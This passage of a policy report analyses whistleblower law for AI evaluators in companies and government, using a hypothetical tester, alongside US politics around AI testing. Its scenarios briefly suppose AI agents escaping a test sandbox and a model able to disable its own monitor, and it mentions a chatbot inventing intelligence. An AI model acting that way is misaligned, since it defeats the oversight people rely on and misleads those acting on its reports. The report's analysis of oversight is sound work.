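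Classification could stop the report from circulating. As a civilian agency, CAISSI could share results with the public and other researchers, but the Journal's analysts thought this was unlikely to continue if security agencies took more control. A classified report can include better evidence, such as intelligence about who might misuse the model. But a university expert without a security clearance could not check Lena's method, and a member of Congress could not quote her. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

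Political appointees may also hesitate to pass on Lena's report if it calls for a policy the president has not endorsed, even if they agree with her. Michael Garcia, who left the federal cybersecurity agency in June 2026, told Sanger and Volz that there was "a fear of getting ahead of the president". He said technology executives had called Trump to complain about possible new policies, which officials then changed or dropped. According to former officials, some people in the administration want to do more about AI safety, but not if it means crossing Trump.

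Competition with China affects which findings are welcome. When the centre published its DeepSeek results, Lutnick presented them as proof that "American AI dominates". The centre's joint assessment of Kimi K3, published after the June halt, was also about a Chinese model. These are only two examples, and both models had real weaknesses. But Lena's finding concerns an American model, so a secretary of commerce could not announce it as a victory. Even the administration's critics tend to focus on competition with China. Khanna's letter is mostly about Chinese models, and the five senators warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards them.

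Lena might not stay long either. Kratsios told Congress that testers are hard to recruit because they could earn more in the private sector. The centre still has some of the best technical staff in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who led work on aligning models at OpenAI. But the centre is so small that losing two or three people could end a line of testing without anyone forbidding it.

### Why officials doubt the warnings

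Some officials have reasons for doubt beyond loyalty to the president. Lutnick suspects that safety rules can serve as a cover for censorship. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of models and hinder innovation. Cairncross has described the administration's task as balancing innovation against keeping AI away from people who would do harm. On that view, the main danger is an adversary with a powerful model, and slowing American industry would increase that danger.

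Hegseth made a similar argument for cutting weapons tests, saying he wanted to accept more risk in buying weapons in order to reduce risk in operations. A soldier who waits two extra years for a drone defence may die because of the delay, and that death would not appear in any test report. This is a serious argument for faster testing, but a weaker one for having fewer testers, because a shortage of testers may itself cause delays.

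After the September 2001 attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney held that the government had to act on even a 1% chance that terrorists would obtain a nuclear weapon. Sanger and Volz contrast this with Washington's response to AI, which some researchers give a more than 10% chance of causing human extinction. Officials who accept Cheney's rule can still reject the AI warnings if they think the chance of extinction is far below 1% or fear a Chinese lead in AI more.

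How much a delay matters depends on the size of the American lead. Khanna's letter cites estimates that Chinese models are three to six months behind. The June order asks companies to submit models up to 30 days before release. Losing all 30 days would use up a sixth to a third of the lead. But a company can keep developing its next model while the government tests the current one, so the real loss is probably much smaller. Publishing a short assessment after the model is on sale would cause no delay.

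## Legal protection for company staff

The United States has no general federal law protecting private-sector staff who report a danger. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that Congress has legislated industry by industry, with statutes for railway workers and food packers but none for AI evaluators. AI employees depend mainly on state law, and on securities law if the danger also involves deceiving investors.

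Suppose Lena still works at her AI company and finds that AI agents could reach the internet from the environment where the company tests their hacking skills. Her manager does nothing, so she writes to California's Attorney General before any agent has got out. Whether the company can legally fire her for this depends on a few phrases in the statutes.

### What the employee must believe

Whistleblower laws that protect more than reports of lawbreaking often use the standard of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which Congress set for federal employees. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), an appeals court applied it by asking how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Courts have not required catastrophic harm, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

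Lena's letter does well on this test because it describes an existing fault in one environment and the attacks that could follow. A forecast that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade would probably do badly, even if its author sincerely believed it. Bullock and Arnold expect that a law with this standard would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms.

The reasonable belief test usually has two parts. The employee must actually believe what they report, and someone with the same knowledge and training must be able to believe it on the same facts. If Lena misread a network diagram that would have confused most engineers, the law would still protect her, but it might not if she had never looked at the diagram. Illinois law requires only a good-faith belief, which is an easier standard to meet.

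### What each side must prove

Several American laws use a two-step rule when an employer may have had mixed motives for dismissing an employee. The employee must first show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor, though it need not have been the main one. The employer must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

Suppose the company dismisses Lena two months after her letter, for discussing work on an unapproved app. A jury thinks there is a 60% chance that the letter contributed to the dismissal, and a 65% chance that the company would have dismissed her without it. Under the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not, the company's defence would succeed. Courts don't put a number on "clear and convincing", but if it required a 75% chance, the defence would fail and Lena would win.

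Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) write in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that California's SB 497 presumes retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a protected report, though the employer can rebut this. They want Congress to adopt the same rule.

### American laws in force

The tables compare the five most relevant laws. All of them use the reasonable-belief test.

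| Law | Who may report | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Any employee | A breach of any law or regulation | A government body, a supervisor, or a colleague who can investigate or correct it |
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who are responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act's safety rules | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor, or another such employee who can investigate or correct it |
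| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Staff of listed companies, their subsidiaries and their contractors | Fraud against shareholders, certain other frauds, or a breach of SEC rules | A federal regulator or law enforcement agency, Congress, or a supervisor |
| Dodd-Frank Act | People who report to the SEC | A breach of securities law | The SEC |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | A supervisor or a public body |

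| Law | What the employer must prove | Main remedies | NDAs and forced arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor Code 1102.5 | Clear and convincing evidence of another reason | Damages, and a penalty of up to $10,000 | Bans policies that block reports, but does not mention contracts or arbitration |
| SB 53 | The same | Court orders, legal fees and other state remedies | Bans contracts that block reports, but does not mention arbitration |
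| Sarbanes-Oxley | The same | Reinstatement, back pay and damages | Overrides both |
| Dodd-Frank | No special rule | Reinstatement and double back pay | An SEC rule bans silencing agreements, but the act does not expressly ban forced arbitration of these claims |
| New York | No special rule | Reinstatement, back pay, and punitive damages in wilful cases | No express rule on either |

Labor Code 1102.5 matters most in practice, because most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California. It applies even when reporting is part of the employee's job, according to the California Legislature's summary of existing law. Without that rule, a company could argue that a risk analyst who reported a violation was only doing ordinary work and was therefore not protected. The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes that the state Attorney General must also run a hotline for reports of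 lawbreaking.

Section 1102.5 does not protect employees who report a risk their company is taking legally. LawAI gives the example of a tester who finds that a model can help someone make a biological weapon if the user bypasses its safeguards. If the company legally releases the model anyway, the statute does not protect the tester for telling the government.

### California's SB 53

California passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, partly to fill this gap. It took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" frontier developers and have more duties.

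The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

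These limits exclude some grave dangers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the definition excludes a model that carries out a cyberattack on a person's instructions, however large the attack. It may also exclude hundreds of deaths if they occur in separate incidents. An employee who expected 49 deaths would not meet the threshold, whereas New York's standard can cover serious harm to one person. Nobody can calculate such numbers precisely for a new model, and LawAI worries that this uncertainty will keep employees quiet.

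An employee can avoid the threshold by reporting a breach of SB 53 itself. The act requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Ignoring the framework therefore breaks state law, and any employee, including a recruiter or an accountant, can report it under 1102.5. Staff have less to report if the framework contains only vague commitments.

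Only "covered employees" are protected when they report a catastrophic risk and no law has been broken. These are employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". As an evaluator, Lena almost certainly qualifies. LawAI thinks a court could read the definition broadly enough to include anyone who works on information security, or narrowly enough to include only part of the safety team.

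Earlier drafts of the bill protected all employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 added the final restrictions, according to the San Francisco Public Press. The California Legislature's analysis lists the "removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the changes. A spokesman for the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said the changes followed discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocates and academics, but Wiener's office would not say who had asked for which edit.

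A covered employee may report a "danger" resulting from a "risk", and both words refer to possible future harm. The text therefore does not support the Public Press's further claim that an employee usually has no protection until somebody has suffered harm. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but the definition of those incidents helps decide which employees the law covers and which incidents a company must report. Wiener also told the Public Press that the law protected reports made before or after harm.

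Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share reports and responses every quarter with directors and officers, except any whom a report accuses. This gives boards information that managers might otherwise keep from them. But if an employee reported a fault in a model nine days before launch, the model could be on sale before either deadline.

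The channel accepts any report made in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects only employees who had reasonable cause for their report. An honest employee with weak grounds could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and dismissed them. LawAI adds that the act does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to find out who made a report.

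Lawyers disagree about the remedies California's AI law gives whistleblowers. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) tells employers that covered staff may sue for any harm they suffer. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages and predicts lawsuits over what staff can recover. The law mentions legal fees and court orders and keeps all other state remedies available, so an employee may have to seek damages under another statute.

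The act's penalty of up to $1 million applies to breaches of its safety rules, not to retaliation. For retaliation, LawAI identifies a state fine of up to $10,000, which is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest company that the act counts as a large developer. Court orders may deter a company more than the fine. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's action would frighten other covered employees. The order stays in force during an appeal.

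SB 53 also limits who may receive a protected report. It does not expressly protect a report to an outside assessor or the press, even if the danger is imminent. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 had talked to METR and Redwood Research, neither of which is a government authority.

### Securities law and New York's law

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects staff at listed companies such as Microsoft and Meta. More than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under the act failed at the Labor Department, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary, according to Gitau and colleagues. Congress later extended the act to subsidiaries, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that it also covers contractors' staff.

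The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 also covers private companies, and it created the SEC's whistleblower awards, which are worth 10% to 30% of the money collected. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC had awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people by mid-2025. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the act's protection from retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so an employee fired after warning only the company must rely on another law.

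Both acts are strong but concern investors. They would protect Lena only if she reasonably believed that her company had broken securities law, for example by misleading shareholders about the test environment.

New York's statute suits AI risk better because it covers contractors and does not require a breach of law. The employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent and serious danger. The Public Press reports that when New York passed its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, it left whistleblower protection to this statute. An evaluator in a New York office may therefore have better protection than a colleague in the same job in San Francisco.

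### The federal bills

In May 2025, US Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792). It would protect current and former employees and contractors of businesses of any size. The protection would cover reports of AI-related breaches of federal law, security lapses that could let somebody steal advanced AI technology, and any "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

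An employee could report to a supervisor, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. An employee who lost their job could win it back, along with double back pay, damages and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration. The two-step rule on proof would apply.

Employees would have to complain to the Labor Department first, and could go to court if it had not decided within 180 days. The bill allows up to six years for a lawsuit, but the department's procedure comes from an aviation safety law that allows only 90 days to file that initial complaint, so an employee who relied on the six-year limit could lose the claim.

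Gitau and colleagues support the bill, but their main objection is to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which they say appears in no other federal whistleblower law. An employee would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company had responded to it badly. The company could cite almost any response, such as a meeting or a new working group, to argue that the employee had no protection. Gitau and colleagues recommend protecting reports of the danger itself.

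Congress has three possible routes to a law:

| Proposal | What has happened | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S.1792 | Grassley sought unanimous consent in late September 2026 | Not passed |
| Amendment to the annual defence bill | Grassley and Coons introduced it in June 2026 | Lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill |
| Great American AI Act | Its sponsors published a draft in June 2026 and then split it into 11 bills | Not passed |

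S.1792 went to the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups urged the committee's chairman to support the bill. Unanimous consent would have avoided a long debate, but any one senator can withhold it. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (Legal 500, 2026) still described S.1792 as pending on 5 November.

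The amendment has a better chance of becoming law as part of the defence bill because Congress passes one almost every year. Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment as nearly identical to S.1792. They say it adds protection for contractors, but S.1792 already covers them.

The Great American AI Act began as a 269-page draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Sayidali and colleagues find its whistleblower provisions weaker overall than those in Grassley's bill. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bills sent to the House science committee cleared it in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped to combine the bills into one package for a vote in December.

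That package could also weaken existing protection. The draft would override, for three years, state laws on how companies build AI models, and Trahan's office said federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If this removed SB 53's safety rules, employees could no longer report a breach of them. Whether employees lost protection overall would depend on how much the federal version provided.

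Any bill not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and supporters would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both houses. Grassley's bill has sponsors from both parties, so the change of control will not necessarily hurt it.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers many more people than the American laws. It protects contractors, shareholders, volunteers, trainees and job applicants, as well as colleagues who help the whistleblower and relatives the employer might punish. LawAI thinks it matters that SB 53 does not cover relatives, since both members of a couple often work in AI in the San Francisco area.

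Since 2 August 2026, the EU Whistleblower Directive has applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. To qualify for protection, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true. They may report a breach that has not happened yet but is very likely to, and can report to their employer or directly to an authority. The Directive protects going public only as a last resort or in an emergency.

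The Directive's rule on proof favours employees more than the American rule does. If employees show that they made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove it had other grounds. Contracts cannot waive these rights, and the Directive explicitly applies this ban to forced arbitration agreements. It also allows people to reveal trade secrets if their report meets the Directive's conditions and the secrets were necessary to expose the breach.

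The Directive also requires a company or authority to acknowledge a report within seven days and to say within three months what it has done or plans to do. An authority can take six months in justified cases. These deadlines prevent a report from being ignored, but a company can train and release a model before that response is due.

The AI Office, which supervises the largest AI models for the European Commission, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and still answer follow-up questions. Gitau and colleagues describe it as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. Someone in California could use it, but would probably struggle to use European law against an American employer that dismissed them. This is because each member state applies the Directive through its own employment law.

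The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, temporarily reduced what people can report. It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, and companies cannot breach these duties until they apply. The delay matters less to staff at frontier AI companies, because the duties for makers of the largest general-purpose models had already started in August 2025.

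### The United Kingdom

British law protects whistleblowers through the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which matters to AI safety mainly because Google DeepMind is based in London. The Act covers employees, agency staff and some contractors, but generally not volunteers or people who are genuinely self-employed. To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to anyone's health or safety. The wrongdoing or danger may be past, present or likely.

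Any contract term that would prevent a protected report is void. An employer that dismisses a worker mainly because of such a report has acted unfairly, and compensation has no upper limit. A dismissed employee can also ask a tribunal within seven days to order that their contract, and therefore their pay, continue until the hearing.

Legal protection depends heavily on who receives the report. A report to the employer is the easiest to protect. A report to an outside body is protected almost as easily if the government has "prescribed" that body for the subject. Prescribed bodies include the Health and Safety Executive, the Information Commissioner and the communications regulator, Ofcom. As of 2025 they did not include the AI Security Institute, the government body best able to understand a warning about a frontier model.

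A worker can still report to the institute, but must meet stricter conditions. The worker must believe the information is substantially true, not be acting for personal gain, and be behaving reasonably in all the circumstances. The worker must also meet a further condition, and having already told the employer much the same thing is enough to meet it. The government could remove most of this uncertainty by adding the institute to the list.

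### One warning under each law

Lena has told her manager that the test environment is unsafe, and she now reports this to a government body. The table assumes that she works where each law applies.

| Law | Would it protect her? | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labor Code 1102.5 | Only if she reasonably believes the company has broken a law | The company's framework may promise nothing specific |
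| SB 53 | Probably, if the possible harm is large enough | A court may think $1 billion of damage too remote |
| Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank | Probably not | The danger is to the public and not to investors |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Probably | The company may argue that the danger is too vague |
| S.1792, if it becomes law | Probably | The company may say it was already responding |
| EU Directive | Uncertain | Testing before release may fall outside the AI Act |
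| UK law | Possibly | The AI Security Institute is not a prescribed body |

Under SB 53, Lena would need evidence of the scale of the harm as well as the fault. The Hugging Face attack began in such an environment, but it does not by itself suggest $1 billion of damage. Her letter would be stronger if she explained how escaped agents could reach a hospital network or a bank. She needs to show only that she has reasonable cause to believe a foreseeable and material risk poses a substantial danger, not that such an attack is likely.

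The employee would be in a stronger position under S.1792 because she told her manager first. If she had gone straight to the government, the company could have said it never had a chance to respond. The security-lapse provision might also help her, but only if the fault could let a person steal the model, which may not be true of a fault that lets an agent escape.

Whether an employee is protected could depend on which government body she writes to. A letter to CAISI appears to meet SB 53's requirement of a "federal authority". The federal bill, S.1792, lists regulators, law enforcement agencies and Congress, and CAISI has no power to regulate. An employee who chose CAISI for its expertise might therefore not be protected by that bill, although a letter to a senator would have qualified.

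The answer under EU law is uncertain because the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but also requires makers of the largest models to reduce systemic risks from developing them. A court would have to reconcile these two provisions. Lena's case would be stronger if the company had already released the model and was testing a new version.

### The gaps

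Some of the people best able to find a dangerous fault do not work for the AI company. If an evaluator at an independent organisation tests a model under a partnership in which the company pays nothing, the evaluator is neither its employee nor its contractor, so S.1792 would probably not protect them from retaliation by the company. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement. That would help invited testers, but not an academic who finds a fault through an ordinary account.

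Equity is another weak point, because a court might not count it as back pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Suppose Lena earns $550,000 a year, half of it in shares, and is out of work for a year after an unlawful dismissal. Double back pay would be $550,000 if a court counted only her salary, and $1.1 million if it also counted her shares.

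Neither amount would replace the $2 million of vested shares she already owns. Gitau and colleagues think S.1792 would probably let her recover those if the company cancelled them, but courts have often treated claims about equity as speculative, and one recently held that stock options are not wages. The bill also bans discrimination in "post-employment" terms, which might stop a company from excluding her from share sales. If the bill explicitly protected equity, she would not have to rely on either interpretation.

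The federal bills would make silencing clauses unenforceable against people who make protected reports, but companies could still write them into contracts and so discourage reports. SB 53 goes further and forbids frontier developers from entering into such contracts with covered employees. Gitau and colleagues want a federal ban modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17.

Many AI researchers in the United States need their employer to sponsor their visas. Dismissal could force them to leave the country long before a court decided their case. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such employees stay and work in the country while a complaint is pending, which would cost the company nothing.

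Finally, these American laws protect people who report a danger but don't require anyone to remove it. California's Attorney General can pass Lena's letter to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, and must publish anonymised statistics on such reports every year from 2027. But LawAI finds no clear mandate for the office to intervene if the company hasn't broken the law. In terms of the earlier formula for when an employee will speak, SB 53 lowers the chance of retaliation but does much less to raise the chance that a report will work.

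### The case for narrower protection

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 53, defended the bill's limits. He told the Public Press that more people might use a law unfairly if it protects too many, and that companies had a legitimate fear of losing trade secrets.

Wider protection can bring in more reports than a regulator can examine. Suppose 300 safety staff send a regulator 6 reports a year, of which 3 are correct, and protecting everyone else at their companies adds 40 more, of which 4 are correct. Correct reports rise from 3 to 7 a year. But if the regulator has time for only 10 investigations a year and chooses them at random, it will find about 1.5 real dangers a year on average, down from 3.

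The office could avoid this by reading the safety staff's reports first and using its four remaining investigations on the others. It would then find 3.4 dangers on average. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a regulator can deal with much of the problem by sorting reports, without leaving most employees unprotected. Deliberately false reports are harder to handle. In the Hamburg experiment, protection led many employees who expected dismissal to invent misconduct. The two-step rule on proof could also make a company reluctant to dismiss a poor performer who had just sent a report.

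The need for secrecy is a stronger reason to limit who can receive a report than who can make one. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights or algorithms by hiring the right employee. That danger is much smaller when employees report confidentially to a government office, and SB 53 exempts their reports from California's public records law.

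Since 2016, federal trade secret law has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected breach of law. If Lena attached monitoring logs containing trade secrets to a report about a danger that breaks no law, this immunity might not cover her. S.1792 protects only a "lawful act", and her company could argue that sending the logs was unlawful. Congress could extend the immunity to reports of a substantial and specific danger. Without that change, she would be safer describing the fault in her letter and letting the authority request the logs.

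The direct cost to companies is small. Bullock and Arnold point out that S.1792 would not make any company test a model, delay a launch or file a form. The low cost may be why some people who usually oppose AI regulation, such as Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reacted favourably to an early version of SB 53. Lawsuits are the larger expense, especially for the small businesses that S.1792 would cover but SB 53 does not.

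Penalties can also be too high. Gitau and colleagues suggest fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. A board that could ignore a $10,000 fine would take one that large seriously. But it might also lead a cautious company to keep a suspected leaker in a sensitive post, or to tell fewer employees about its most dangerous work so that fewer could report it.

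## Legal protection and dissent channels for government staff

A general law protects most US civil servants who report danger, but no such law covers company staff. Suppose again that Lena has left her company to test models at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. She finds that an unreleased model can disable its own monitor, and her director deletes this finding from the report that goes to other agencies.

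### The Whistleblower Protection Act

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 forbids federal managers from punishing an employee for a protected disclosure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024), an employee may report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, as well as any breach of law, abuse of authority, gross mismanagement or serious waste of public money. As under the main laws for company staff, the employee needs only a reasonable belief that the information shows one of these.

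The act protects reports to an unusually wide range of recipients. An employee can tell a supervisor, a member of Congress or a newspaper, unless a statute specifically forbids the disclosure or the information is classified. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter about cancelled security missions, because his agency's secrecy regulation did not count as a law that forbade the disclosure.

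Lena should still be careful with the press, because her results contain a company's trade secrets. The federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to reveal them without authority, and her department could argue that this removes her whistleblower protection. She can avoid this problem by reporting to an inspector general or to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that protects federal whistleblowers. Federal whistleblower law protects reports to either of them even if the information is secret.

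The Special Counsel has 45 days to decide whether Lena's report is substantially likely to show wrongdoing or danger. If so, the secretary of commerce must investigate and reply in writing, normally within 60 days, and the Special Counsel sends the reply to the president and to committees in Congress. Few company employees can force a written answer. But the secretary would be investigating his own department, and the two deadlines add up to 105 days. Companies submit models to the government at most 30 days before release, so this model could be on sale before anyone replied.

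If her director punishes her, Lena can complain to the Special Counsel, who can ask the department to remedy the harm. She can take the case to the Merit Systems Protection Board after 120 days, or sooner if the Special Counsel closes it. The Board applies the same two-step rule on proof as several of the laws that protect company staff. Either side can then appeal to a federal court.

### When a warning counts as a policy disagreement

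The act does not protect "a communication concerning policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority", unless the employee reasonably believes that it shows one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing or danger. This exclusion is reasonable because officials have to be able to make lawful decisions that their staff dislike. Without it, anyone who lost an argument over policy could claim protection from dismissal.

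A warning about AI often contains both a fact and an opinion about policy, which makes it difficult for risk analysts. The table shows how the wording of Lena's report could change her position.

| What Lena reports | Would the act protect her? |
|---|---|
| The government should not allow models this capable | Probably not, because this is an opinion about policy |
| This model can disable its monitor, and hospitals will start using it next week | Probably, as a substantial and specific danger |
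| My director deleted the finding, so other agencies think the model is safe | Probably, if she reasonably believes that the deletion creates a danger |
| Two testers cannot check this many models properly | Uncertain, because it could be gross mismanagement or a dispute about budgets |

The third row relies on a 2012 amendment on censorship, which the amendment defines as "any effort to distort, misrepresent, or suppress research, analysis, or technical information". A disclosure of censorship gets the same protection as any other if the employee reasonably believes the censorship will lead to lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, danger or another listed wrong. This may be the most useful part of the act for a government tester, because it is much easier to prove that someone deleted a paragraph than that a catastrophe will happen.

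On the last row, the board has defined gross mismanagement as a decision or failure to act that creates a substantial risk of seriously harming the agency's ability to do its job. A shortage of testers could fit that definition. *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 study by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives a similar example from the Energy Department. If the department closed a programme for detecting nuclear explosions, it is unclear whether a court would treat an employee's objection as a report of danger to the public or merely as a policy dispute.

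### Staff whose job is to warn

Employees whose principal job is to regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing have to prove more than others when they claim retaliation for a report made in the normal course of that job. Besides showing that the report contributed to a punishment, they must show that the agency acted in reprisal, which the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Kim Farrington v. Department of Transportation* describes as proving an improper, retaliatory motive. Congress presumably wanted to let managers correct an investigator's ordinary work without facing a retaliation case each time. But motive is hard to prove, as the disputed dismissals at AI companies show.

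In *Salazar* (2022), the Merit Systems Protection Board held that this rule does not apply to employees who have a different principal job. It probably would not apply to Lena, since she mainly measures what models can do, and a dangerous model is not in itself wrongdoing. It probably would apply to an auditor who checks whether agencies obey the government's AI rules.

The Constitution gives even less protection to warnings that government staff give as part of their jobs. Richard Ceballos, a prosecutor in Los Angeles, wrote a memo to his superiors questioning whether a sworn statement that police had used to get a search warrant was true. He said his office then punished him. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. The majority reasoned that a government employer, like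 a private one, needs control over what its employees say in their official roles.

An employee who speaks as a private citizen has a better chance of First Amendment protection. Under an earlier case, *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a court weighs the employee's interest in discussing a public matter against the government's interest in running its services efficiently. A letter from Lena to a newspaper about AI policy might therefore have some protection. Her test report has none because writing it is part of her job, which makes the Whistleblower Protection Act more important to her, since it can cover reports made on duty.

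A current case may show how much the Constitution protects open dissent. Wagner's *Fired EPA dissenters sue for reinstatement, alleging First Amendment violations* (2026) reports that seven former Environmental Protection Agency employees sued in July 2026 after the agency fired them for signing a public "declaration of dissent". They say they signed in their personal capacities, and that the agency chose to fire them because they had fewer job protections than other signers.

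### Intelligence staff

The act excludes the CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency and several other intelligence bodies. The president can also exclude any unit that mainly does intelligence work, if he does so before the employee is punished. The act does not list Special Operations Command, where a chatbot's false report nearly led troops to board a Chinese ship. A civilian analyst who raised concerns there might therefore be covered, but one who raised the same concerns at the Defense Intelligence Agency would not be.

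Excluded staff have a separate route to Congress under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. They can report an "urgent concern", such as a serious problem or a breach of law in an intelligence activity, to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the report seems credible. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency or the director of national intelligence, who then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general doesn't find it credible, the employee can approach the committees directly, but must first give notice and follow instructions on how to do so securely.

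In 2019 an intelligence officer used this route to report President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress after the Justice Department advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an urgent concern. The two deadlines allow at most 21 days in total. Congress received the complaint after 44 days, and only after the delay had become a public scandal. An analyst with a less newsworthy complaint about an AI system could not count on the same public pressure to release it.

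Even 21 days would have been far too long in the Special Operations Command case, because aircraft were already in the air. The route is better suited to an ongoing problem, such as an agency's continued use of a chatbot that invents intelligence. But the definition of an urgent concern excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters", so the agency could argue that its choice of software was a matter of policy.

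A separate law forbids retaliation against intelligence staff for reporting through approved channels, but it leaves enforcement to the president, and these employees cannot take their case to the Merit Systems Protection Board. An agency can also end an analyst's career by withdrawing their security clearance, and courts rarely question its reasons.

Classification also limits whistleblower protection for other federal employees. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects them when they give classified information to Congress only if an agency outside the intelligence community classified it and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods. If the Commerce Department classified Lena's finding, she could probably take it to a senator. If the National Security Agency classified it, she would have to go to an inspector general or the Special Counsel. No whistleblower law protects giving classified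 information to a reporter, which can be a crime.

### Dissent without an accusation

An analyst may want to say that a decision is mistaken without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. Several agencies have formal channels for this, most of them created after a disaster. POGO distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement from those that have to resolve it. The figures in the table come from POGO's study and are no later than 2020.

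| Channel | Origin | Use | What happens to a dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department's Dissent Channel | Vietnam War, 1971 | Usually 5–10 a year | Policy staff normally reply within 60 days |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Differing Professional Opinion process | Three Mile Island, 1979 | About 3 a year | A panel of experts investigates, and staff can appeal |
| The same commission's Non-Concurrence Process | Added in 2006 | About 15 a year | Managers consider the objection before the decision is final |
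| NASA's dissent process | Columbia disaster, 2003 | No central count | Staff can appeal as far as the head of NASA |
| NASA's Safety Reporting System | Challenger disaster, 1986 | About 25 a year | Safety officials investigate an anonymous report |

Dissent sent through the State Department's channel has occasionally changed policy. In 2013 the diplomat David Holmes used the channel to argue that overlapping offices were confusing policy on Afghanistan and Pakistan, and the department's leaders reconsidered how they had organised the work. More often, the reply restates the government's position. Joseph Cassidy challenged the embassy's political strategy in Iraq about five years after the invasion, and later heard informally that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop a strategy already under way.

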